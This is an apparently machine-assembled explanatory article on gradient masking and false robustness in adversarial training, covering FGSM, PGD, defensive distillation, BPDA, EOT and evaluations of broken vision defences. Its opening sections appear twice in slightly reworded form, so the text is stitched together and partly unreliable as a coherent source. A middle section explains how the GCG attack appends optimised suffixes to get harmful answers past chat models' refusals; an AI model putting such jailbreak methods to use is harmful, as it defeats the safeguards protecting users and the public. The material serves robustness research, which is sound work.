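# Gradient masking and false robustness from adversarial training against weak attacks

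## What is the difference between being robust and defeating an attack?

Adversarial training is a method for making machine learning models harder to fool. During training, an attack algorithm alters the training examples so that the current model fails on them, and the model then learns from the altered versions. If the attack is weak, the model can learn to defeat it while remaining vulnerable to stronger attacks, and anyone who tests the model with the same weak attack will overestimate its robustness. Researchers have repeatedly documented this fault in image classification, where they named it gradient masking. Some language models now go through a related kind of training, with attacks on the number vectors that represent pieces of text, and it is an open question to what extent this training has the same fault.

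An adversarial input is an ordinary input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) did this to GoogLeNet, an image classifier, by shifting pixel values by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. They explained that a unit in a network adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. If someone shifts each of n inputs by ε in the direction that increases the sum, the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. A photograph has many thousands of pixel values, so shifts too small to see can add up to a large change in the output.

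An attacker who can make unlimited changes can fool any model, for example by replacing a cat with a dog, so a claim of robustness is meaningful only relative to a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. The limit on the size of the change is called the perturbation radius, ε. In the most common threat model for images, the attacker may change every pixel value by up to ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the usual ε is 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, while a black-box attacker has only partial information, such as the model's answers to queries.

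A model is robust at an input if no change that the threat model allows will make it fail. A failed attack doesn't prove this, because it tests only some of the allowed changes. Goodfellow (2018) explains in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that a successful attack proves a change of some size is enough to fool the model. Attacks can therefore give only an upper bound on the smallest change needed, but a security guarantee requires a lower bound.

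### Attacks, and training against them

An attack searches the allowed region for an input that the model gets wrong, usually using the loss to decide how to change the input. The loss L(θ, x, y) is large when a model with weights θ gives a low probability to the correct answer y for the input x. Its gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, gives how fast the loss changes as each input value increases. Ordinary training uses gradients to adjust the weights and lower the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise it.

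Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed the cheapest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method computes one gradient, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction. If the loss were a linear function of the input, this would be the worst allowed change. For a real network, the method relies on the slope at x still holding at the edge of the region. This works often enough on undefended networks. At a radius of 0.25 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, Goodfellow and colleagues found that one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits.

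Projected gradient descent (PGD) makes many smaller bets and checks the slope again after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. Attackers usually start PGD from a random point near x and often run it several times from different starting points.

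Adversarial training puts such an attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the goal its standard form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the highest loss that any change δ in the allowed set S can cause on a given example. The outer minimization chooses the weights that make the average of these maximums over the data as small as possible. If the result is close to zero, this guarantees that the loss is small for every allowed change, because none can cause a loss above the maximum.

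The trouble is that nobody knows how to compute the inner maximum for a large network in reasonable time. What the training loop actually does is take a batch of examples, run an attack on each (call it the inner attack), compute the loss at whatever point the attack returned, and adjust the weights to lower that loss. Write δ_A(θ) for the change that inner attack A finds against the model with weights θ. Training then minimises the average of L(θ, x + δ_A(θ), y), and the only relation between this and the real objective is

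$$L(\theta, x+\delta_A(\theta), y)\;\le\;\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

A low training loss can mean either that the right-hand side is also low, and the model is robust, or that the right-hand side is still high and the inner attack no longer comes close to it. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) described this problem for one-step attacks and called the second outcome a degenerate minimum. Training can reach this minimum because θ appears twice on the left. The weights determine both how the model responds to an altered input and the gradients that the attack follows, and hence which altered input it produces. Training can lower the loss through either effect, and the objective doesn't distinguish between them. Tramèr and colleagues compared the second to reward hacking, where a system scores well on the formal objective by means its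 designer did not intend.

A stronger inner attack narrows the gap between the two sides of the inequality, which is the reason to train with PGD. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The clustering supports the conjecture but doesn't prove it, though the models they trained this way have remained robust under later attacks. On CIFAR-10, with an inner attack of seven PGD steps, their network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty. Three years later Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran AutoAttack, a fixed set of four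 attacks, one of which uses no gradients, and lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 44.04%. When robustness is partial but real, better attacks reduce accuracy by some points, and then it more or less stops falling.

Adversarial training may not work when the inner attack is weak. This fault deserves attention because adversarial training's record could easily lead a reader to assume that it works. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann et al., 2024) reports that empirical defences of image classifiers have all been broken, with the notable exception of those based on adversarial training.

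### Gradient masking and obfuscated gradients

A model masks its gradients when adversarial inputs exist but following the gradients does not lead an attack to them. In a truly robust model, following the gradients does not lead to an adversarial input either, because there is none to reach. The two cases can therefore look identical to someone who runs only a gradient attack.

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) gave an early definition of gradient masking, which covered models that lack "useful gradients". Goodfellow's later definition is broader and includes gradients that are too small, too noisy or point the wrong way, whether or not the defender intended this. In his example, every input value is rounded to the nearest of 255 levels before it enters the network. The network behaves almost exactly as before and is just as easy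 to fool, but its output is now a staircase, flat between the steps, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere.

Masking hides the weak directions without removing them, and an attacker can look for them using another model. Papernot and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the target, attacked the imitation, and used the altered inputs on the target. Against a target trained on adversarial examples of radius 0.15, an attack of radius 0.3 succeeded 10.12% of the time with the target's own gradients and 38.54% of the time with the imitation's. An attacker who knows less about the target should not do better, so this strongly suggests that the target's gradients were misleading. But when the target was trained at radius 0.3 and the attack had radius 0.4, the target's own gradients worked better, succeeding 29.56% of the time compared with 10.30% for the imitation's.

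Many people use "obfuscated gradients" and "gradient masking" interchangeably. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which introduced the first term, reserves it for defences whose design necessarily causes masking, for example through a step with no derivative, random changes to the input, or a computation so deep that gradients vanish on the way back. The paper reports obfuscated gradients in seven of the nine defences it examined from a single conference. It treats models that learn to break gradient descent during training as a separate case. The distinction is whether the masking comes from the architecture or from the weights. It does not depend on intent, because by the paper's account a designer can build an obfuscating component without realising it.

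I would not fuss over the vocabulary if the two cases called for the same response, but they don't.

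## What is the difference between being robust and defeating an attack?

Adversarial training is a method for making machine learning models harder to fool. During training, an attack algorithm alters examples so that the current model fails on them, and the model then learns from the altered versions. If the attack used in training is weak, the model can learn to make that attack fail while stronger attacks still succeed. Testing the model with the same weak attack will then overestimate its robustness. Researchers have documented this problem repeatedly in image classification, where they named it gradient masking. Some language models now go through a related kind of training, with attacks that alter the vectors of numbers representing pieces of text, and it is an open question how far this training has the same problem.

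An adversarial input is an ordinary input that someone has deliberately changed a little so that a model gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fooled GoogLeNet, an image classifier, by shifting pixel values by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. They explain that a unit in a network adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. If each of n inputs shifts by ε in the direction that increases the sum, the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. A photograph has many thousands of pixel values, so shifts too small to see can add up to a large change in the output.

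An attacker who can change an input without limit can fool any model, for example by replacing a cat with a dog, so a claim of robustness is meaningful only relative to a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. The limit on the size of the change is called the perturbation radius, ε. In the most common threat model for images, the attacker may change every pixel value by up to ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the usual ε is 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, while a black-box attacker has only partial information, such as the model's outputs for chosen queries.

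A model is robust at an input if no change allowed by the threat model makes it fail. Defeating an attack shows only that the model withstood the changes that attack tried. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) explains that a successful attack proves a change of some size is enough to fool the model. Attacks can therefore give only an upper limit on the smallest change needed, but a security guarantee requires a lower limit.

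### Attacks, and training against them

An attack usually searches the allowed region using the gradient of the loss. The loss L(θ, x, y) is large when a model with weights θ gives a low probability to the correct answer y for the input x. Its gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, shows how quickly the loss would change with a small increase in each input value. The attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss, whereas ordinary training uses gradients to change the weights and lower the loss.

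The cheapest version is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method computes one gradient, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction. If the loss were a linear function of the input, this would be the worst allowed change. For a real network, the method assumes that the slope at x still holds at the edge of the allowed region. It often works on undefended networks. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits.

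Projected gradient descent (PGD) makes many smaller bets and checks the slope again after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any point outside the allowed region back to the nearest point inside it. Attackers usually start PGD from a random point near x and often run it several times from different starting points.

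Adversarial training puts such an attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the largest loss that any change δ in the allowed set S can cause on a given example. The objective is to choose the weights that minimize the average of this loss over the data. An average close to zero comes with a guarantee, because when the maximum loss is small, the loss is small for every allowed change.

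The trouble is that nobody knows how to compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network in reasonable time. What the training loop actually does is take a batch of examples, run an attack on each (the inner attack), compute the loss at whatever point the attack returned, and adjust the weights to lower that loss. Write δ_A(θ) for the change that inner attack A finds against the model with weights θ. Training then minimises the average of L(θ, x + δ_A(θ), y), and all that ties this to the real objective is

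$$L(\theta, x+\delta_A(\theta), y)\;\le\;\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

A low training loss therefore has two possible explanations. Either the right-hand side is also low and the model is robust, or the right-hand side is still high and the inner attack no longer comes close to reaching it. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) described both outcomes for one-step attacks and called the second a degenerate minimum. This minimum is possible because θ appears twice on the left. The weights determine both the model's output on an altered input and the gradients the attack follows to produce that input. Training can lower the loss through either effect, and the objective does not distinguish between them. The paper compares the degenerate case to reward hacking, where a system scores well on its formal objective by means its designer did not intend.

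A stronger inner attack should narrow the gap between the two sides of the inequality, which is the reason to use PGD. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The clustering is evidence for this, not proof, but the models they trained with PGD have held up. On CIFAR-10, with an inner attack of seven PGD steps, their network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty. Three years later, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested the network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. Its CIFAR-10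 accuracy fell to 44.04%. When robustness is partial but real, as it is here, better attacks lower accuracy by some points before it more or less stops falling.

Adversarial training may not work when the attack used during training is weak. This fault is easy to overlook because adversarial training has a better record than other defences. According to Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, all empirical defences of image classifiers have ended up broken except those based on adversarial training.

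### Gradient masking and obfuscated gradients

A model masks its gradients when adversarial inputs exist but the gradients fail to lead an attack to them. A gradient attack also fails on a truly robust model, since there are no adversarial inputs to find. The two cases can therefore look identical if a gradient attack is the only test.

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) gave an early definition of gradient masking, which covered models that lack "useful gradients". Goodfellow's later definition is broader and includes gradients that are too small, are too noisy or point the wrong way, whether or not the defender intended this. His example is a staircase function that rounds every input value up to the next of 255 levels before the network receives it. The network behaves almost exactly as before and is just as easy to fool, but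 its output is now flat between the steps, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere.

Masking hides the directions in which a model is weak without removing them, and an attacker can look for them using another model. Papernot and colleagues trained a second model to imitate the target, attacked the imitation, and tried the altered inputs on the target. When the target had trained on adversarial examples of radius 0.15, an attack of radius 0.3 succeeded 10.12% of the time using the target's own gradients and 38.54% of the time using the imitation's. An attacker who knows less about the target should not do better, so this strongly suggests that the target's gradients were misleading. But when the target trained at radius 0.3 and the attack had radius 0.4, the attack succeeded more often with the target's own gradients (29.56%) than with the imitation's (10.30%).

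"Obfuscated gradients" is a narrower term than "gradient masking". Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, reserved it for defences whose design necessarily causes masking, such as those that use a step with no derivative, random changes to the input, or a computation so deep that gradients vanish on the way back. They found obfuscated gradients in seven of the nine defences they examined from a single conference. On their account, a designer can build such a defence without realising it, so the term separates masking caused by the design from masking a model learns during training, whether or not anyone intended it.

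When gradient masking comes from a designed component, a tester who suspects this can find the component in the code and replace it with something smoother. Training against weak attacks instead produces learned masking, which is in the model's weights and has no separate component to remove. The tester has to infer it from how the model behaves under different attacks.

### A worked example

Take a model with two classes whose raw outputs for some image are 2 for the right class and 0 for the wrong one, a margin of 2. The softmax function turns raw outputs into probabilities, and here it gives the wrong class 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the right class's probability, about 0.13. With z for the raw outputs and p for the probabilities, the gradient works out to

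$$\nabla_x L = p_{\text{wrong}} \cdot \nabla_x\,(z_{\text{wrong}} - z_{\text{right}})$$

The attack therefore moves in the direction that reduces the margin. If some allowed change to the input lowers the margin from 2 to −0.5, so that the model picks the wrong class, PGD has a fair chance of finding that change.

Multiplying both outputs by 100 doesn't change which one is larger, so the model makes the same decision on every image. The change that took the margin from 2 to −0.5 now takes it from 200 to −50, and still fools the model. But the probability of the wrong class at the original image is now about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the probability to zero, and the gradient becomes zero too. Because the sign of zero is zero, FGSM returns the image unchanged, and PGD stays where it started.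 A random start helps only if it lands where the original margin is below about 1.04, because the probability rounds to zero once the scaled margin exceeds roughly 104.

In exact arithmetic, the scaling would not have affected the attack, because FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, and a tiny positive factor does not change the sign. The apparent robustness here comes entirely from rounding error, so the attack can be fixed easily by dividing the outputs by 100 before computing the loss, or by having it optimize the margin directly.

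This has happened to real models. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that defensive distillation, an early defence, raised the average size of a digit classifier's raw outputs from 5.8 to 482. Once they divided the outputs back down and made two smaller changes, their attack succeeded on 96.4% of images. Croce and Hein found the same thing in a CIFAR-10 model that classified 81.30% of clean images correctly. Under a strong attack on the cross-entropy loss it still scored 79.67%, which would have made it by far the most robust model of its kind, but under the full AutoAttack it scored 40.22%. The model's own paper had reported 43.17%, so it had not relied on the higher figure, but a tester who ran only the cross-entropy attack would have been misled.

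Training can also defeat an attack through scaling, without anyone multiplying by 100 by hand. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks against fixed-size changes to the hidden layers instead of the image, training made the hidden values in networks with no upper limit on them so large that the changes were negligible. This differs from a vanishing gradient because it reduces the attack's relative size instead of misdirecting it.

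### Language models

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents it, and then uses the tokens so far to assign a probability to every possible next token. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets the harmful answer anyway. Researchers usually measure vulnerability by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer.

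Text has no natural counterpart to "no pixel by more than 8 steps", and a token cannot change by a small amount. The best-known gradient attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), instead searches over token replacements. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) leave the harmful request as it is and add a suffix of tokens after it. They choose a target opening for the answer, such as "Sure, here is" followed by the content of the request. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model produces this opening, and this time the attacker tries to lower it. At each step GCG uses gradients to shortlist promising replacements for every token in the suffix, draws a random batch from the shortlists, runs the model on each candidate to get its exact loss, and keeps the best. On Vicuna, an open chat model, it obtained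 99 of 100 harmful behaviours. Because GCG uses the gradient only to make the shortlists and picks the winner by exact loss, it can tolerate a somewhat inaccurate gradient, though one that carries no information would reduce it to random search.

An ASR has the same weakness as accuracy under attack, because it describes only the attacks somebody ran. It also depends on how success is scored. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) followed Zou and colleagues in counting an attack as successful whenever the answer contained none of a list of stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", so gibberish would count as a success. As *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) points out, reports also typically give ASR under a fixed budget of queries, which treats all attacks as requiring equal resources.

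GCG is slow because every step runs the model on a batch of candidate prompts. An embedding attack instead changes the embeddings directly with gradient steps, much as PGD changes pixels. The resulting vectors may not match any text a user could type, but the attack is fast enough to run inside a training loop. Algorithms such as CAT do this, using a few gradient steps to approximate the maximum in the training objective.

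## How did vision defences hide their gradients?

Shrinking a model's gradients can hinder attacks that follow them without making the model's decisions any harder to change. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) introduced defensive distillation to shrink gradients, on the reasoning that where they are large, a small change to the input changes the output a lot.

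### Defensive distillation

The method trains the same network architecture twice, using a softmax with an extra setting, the temperature T:

$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l(x)/T}}$$

Here zᵢ is the raw output for class i, and a high temperature pulls the probabilities closer together. The first network trains on ordinary labels at a high temperature. A second network then trains at the same temperature, using the first network's probabilities for each training image (say, 0.6 for a 7 and 0.4 for a 1) as labels. The defender uses the second network to classify new images, with the temperature set back to 1. In the designers' tests, the success rate of an attack that alters a small number of pixels fell from 95% to under 0.5%, and the gradients shrank by a factor of 10³⁰.

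The designers explained this by differentiating the softmax. The derivative contains a factor of 1/T, so a higher temperature gives a smaller gradient if the raw outputs z are fixed. But training changes the raw outputs. Because the loss depends only on z/T, the network can cancel the division by learning raw outputs T times larger, and Carlini and Wagner found that it does. The outputs stay large when the defender sets T back to 1, as in the worked example, except that here training enlarged them.

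One version of the few-pixel attack reads the raw outputs directly, which avoids any masking by the softmax, but it failed too. Carlini and Wagner attributed this to the attack weighing every change in a raw output equally. Raising an output from −100 to −90 leaves that class with practically no probability, while lowering the largest output from 10 to 0 can change the decision. Distillation worsens the problem by making the outputs larger. Their repaired attack changed 36.4 pixels on average against a distilled network. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded less often, 86% of the time, and changed 45 pixels. The comparison is not quite fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but it gives no sign that distillation helped.

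The same month, Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Rounding to zero can't fully account for this. In a second paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) noted that FGSM still failed after they divided the outputs by T, and could not explain why. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* suggests that distillation flattens the model in a small neighbourhood of each training point, so gradients there give an attacker little information about how the model behaves further away. It reports that images altered by running FGSM on an undistilled imitation of the model fooled the distilled model at every temperature tested. The paper concludes that resisting infinitesimal changes is a form of gradient masking, and that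 defenders should aim to resist changes of a finite size.

In their second paper, Carlini and Wagner built three attacks, one for each common way of measuring the size of a change to an image, and all three succeeded on every distilled network they tested. When size was measured as the largest change to any pixel value, distillation raised the average change an attacker needed from 0.16 to 0.18 on MNIST and from 0.013 to 0.023 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure of 0.023 is still below the usual radius of 0.031. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepted that attackers could evade the original method and proposed a variant.

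### The 2018 case study and shattered gradients

After distillation, designers began to test their defences against multi-step attacks, and new defences that seemed to survive them kept appearing. Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences accepted in 2018 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, whose designers claimed white-box robustness without proving it. They left out two defences that came with proofs and one presented as secure only against black-box attacks. They attacked each of the nine under the threat model its designers had chosen, and sorted the obfuscated gradients they found into three kinds.

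Gradients are "shattered" when they don't exist or are wrong, either because a defence contains a step with no useful derivative or because of numerical error. Thermometer encoding is a clear case. It replaces each pixel value x, between 0 and 1, with a row of l binary digits:

$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With ten levels, thermometer encoding turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel almost always leaves the code unchanged, so the derivative is zero except at the thresholds, where it is undefined. Ordinary PGD can't work on such an input, so the designers built their own attack on the binary codes. Under that attack, at radius 0.031 on CIFAR-10, a model with the encoding kept 50% accuracy. Adversarial training with seven steps of the same attack raised accuracy to 80%.

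Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) lets an attacker estimate gradients through a layer fⁱ that has no useful derivative. Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which runs the input through the network to get the loss, and a backward pass, which multiplies derivatives from the loss back to the input. The attacker finds a smooth function g that gives roughly the same outputs as fⁱ, then uses the real fⁱ in the forward pass and the derivative of g in the backward pass.

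The simplest case is a preprocessor p that returns nearly the same image it received, as JPEG compression does. Then g can be the identity function, whose derivative is 1, and the gradient at an image x̂ becomes

$$\nabla_x f(p(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=p(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker runs the preprocessor, takes the classifier's gradient at the processed image, applies the step to the unprocessed image, and repeats. Each step is slightly inaccurate, so the attack often needs more steps. Athalye and colleagues found that using g in the forward pass as well as the backward pass made the attack many times less effective against one defence and useless against another.

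For thermometer encoding they replaced each jump with a ramp,

$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\,0),\,1)$$

which starts to rise at the threshold where the real code jumps. Against the model with encoding alone, accuracy fell to 1% at radius 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. The adversarially trained version fell from 80% to 30%, which is worse than PGD training achieves with no encoding at all. They put this down to the inner attack: the model had trained against a comparatively weak one and could not cope with a stronger one.

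### Stochastic gradients

Some defences draw random numbers for every prediction, so the gradient changes each time. Stochastic activation pruning, for example, sets randomly chosen values in each layer to zero and scales up the rest. An attacker who computes one gradient gets it from one random version of the network, but the next prediction comes from a different version. The designers had tested the defence only with single-step attacks, which are especially unreliable against randomised defences.

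Expectation over transformation (EOT) attacks the average of all these networks instead. If t is a random transformation drawn from a distribution 𝒯, the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, and the attacker can estimate it from k draws:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

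At each step the attacker makes k fresh draws, averages their gradients and uses the average to update the image. Ten draws were enough against activation pruning, once Athalye and colleagues also fixed a division by numbers close to zero. Accuracy fell to 9% at radius 0.015 and 0% at 0.031. Even when they counted an attack as successful only if the model got the image wrong ten times out of ten, accuracy at radius 0.031 stayed below 10%.

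Another of the nine defences resizes a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width below 331 pixels and then pads it at random to 331. This allows 12,528 arrangements, and the designers called an attack over a large share of them "computationally impossible". Their strongest test used a small fixed set of arrangements and left the model with 32.8% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Athalye and colleagues found that this attack had overfitted to the fixed set. EOT needs only a fair sample of the arrangements, and it reduced accuracy to 0%.

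### Vanishing and exploding gradients

The backward pass multiplies the derivatives of every step in a computation. A hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 multiply to about 14,000. The gradient of a long computation can therefore easily become too small or too large to use. A defence that runs an optimisation loop before classifying an image behaves like an extremely deep network in this respect.

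Defense-GAN, one such defence, relies on a generator G, a network that has learned to turn a vector of random numbers z into a realistic handwritten digit. Given an image x, the defence uses gradient descent to search for the z that brings G(z) closest to x, then passes G(z) to the classifier instead of x. This is meant to remove the adversarial part of the image, on the assumption that G can produce only natural-looking digits.

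Reparameterization lets the attacker avoid differentiating through the search. Call the search g. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs the search would leave alone, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z, and considers only images of the form x = h(z). The search then drops out, and the attacker can follow the gradient of f(h(z)) with respect to z. For Defense-GAN the generator itself can serve as h, because the closest generated image to a generated image is that same image. The attack solves

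$$\min_z\; \|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(G(z))$$

where ℓ is small when the classifier makes the mistake the attacker wants, and c sets how much this counts against staying close to x. The gradient has to pass through the generator only once. The attack took under a minute per image and always succeeded, with changes 1.46 times as large on average as an undefended classifier required.

This defeated the idea behind Defense-GAN but not its implementation, because the real search is imperfect. Given an image the generator could have made exactly, the search often returns a slightly different one, which was enough to undo the attack. Athalye and colleagues went back to BPDA, which succeeded 45% of the time. So in this case study, reparameterization alone didn't break any defence as its designers had built it. BPDA also worked against PixelDefend, the other defence with vanishing gradients,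 which uses a generative model to clean up an image before classifying it.

### What the nine defences were worth

Of the seven defences, out of nine, that relied on obfuscated gradients, Athalye and colleagues count six as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partially broken. For five of them, the designers' results can be set beside the new ones:

| Defence | Kind of obfuscation | Accuracy under the designers' attacks | Accuracy under the new attacks |
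|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, no adversarial training | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations (such as rebuilding an image from patches of clean ones) | Shattered | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN, strongest version | Vanishing or exploding | over 95% | 55% |

In the original results table, a single star marks thermometer encoding, input transformations and PixelDefend. Their designers also proposed combining these defences with adversarial training, but the starred figures are for the defences alone. Thermometer encoding is listed at 0%, for example, while the combined model kept 30%. The remaining robustness seems to have come from the adversarial training. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier gave no improvement. Defense-GAN has two stars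 because its 55% comes from the imperfect search, while the principle behind it has 0% accuracy.

"Completely" slightly overstates how badly two of the defences were broken. PixelDefend kept 9% accuracy, and the remaining broken entry, a detector that identifies adversarial images by their distances from other images, kept 5%. The detector was never intended as a defence. Athalye and colleagues made adversarial images without taking it into account, and it failed to catch them when the classifier was confident in its wrong answers. It passed 97% of those images as clean, compared with 98% of the images that really were clean.

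### Why PGD adversarial training survived

The PGD training of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.031, and Athalye and colleagues found no obfuscated gradients in it. Part of the reason is that the trained model is an ordinary network at test time, with no step that breaks the gradient, no random draws and no long loop. Gradient attacks also behaved normally on it, succeeding on some images and failing on others, and Mądry and colleagues had checked for all five warning signs of masking that the case study lists. Training against PGD probably helped too, because a model that misdirected only the attack's first gradient would still have a high training loss.

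This evidence doesn't prove that 47% is the true figure, and AutoAttack later reduced the measured accuracy by a few more points. Athalye and colleagues wrote only that they "believe" the method causes no obfuscation. They also cautioned that others had found adversarial training difficult on ImageNet, and that training against one measure of perturbation size gives only limited protection under another.

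The result also doesn't show that adversarial training works in general. Mądry and colleagues trained their model with seven steps of PGD, and it held up. The thermometer encoding model was also trained with seven steps, using an attack designed for it, but a better attack cut its accuracy by 50 points. The number of steps in an inner attack is therefore a poor guide to its strength, which also depends on whether the model's gradients help the attack find adversarial examples. The ninth defence, cascade adversarial training, had no obfuscated gradients, and its designers had tested it with a strong attack, so their claim stood. But they claimed only about 15% accuracy at radius 0.015, where PGD training keeps over 70%.

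### Thirteen more defences in 2020

Two years later, nearly every new defence was tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned with knowledge of the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them without needing new techniques.

One of the thirteen defences, the k-winners-take-all network, was designed to hide its gradients. It keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, so the loss surface is broken into many small plateaus, and the gradient describes only the plateau the image is on. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the plateaus by averaging gradients over 20,000 random points around the image. Their attack reduced the ordinarily trained version's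 accuracy under attack from 13.1% to 0%. The adversarially trained version, for which the designers had reported 50.0%, fell to 0.16%. PGD training alone gives over 40% on the same architecture, so the defence made adversarial training much less effective instead of strengthening it.

ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs them, had the same problem to a lesser degree. The adversarially trained version's accuracy under attack dropped from 50% to 32% once the attack averaged over the randomness. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the attack used in training had been too weak to find anything near the worst case for this defence. Including thermometer encoding, three defences made a working training method less effective, probably by weakening the attack it trains against.

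Numerical error masked gradients again in a defence based on error-correcting codes, which passed its outputs through exponentials and logarithms that should have cancelled but were unstable in floating-point arithmetic. Its designers reported 57% accuracy at radius 0.031 and nearly 40% at radius 0.5, where an attacker can turn any image plain grey. They took the decline in accuracy as evidence against gradient masking, though no classifier should do that well on plain grey images. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unstable operations, attacked with a better loss and several restarts, and brought accuracy at radius 0.031 below 5%.

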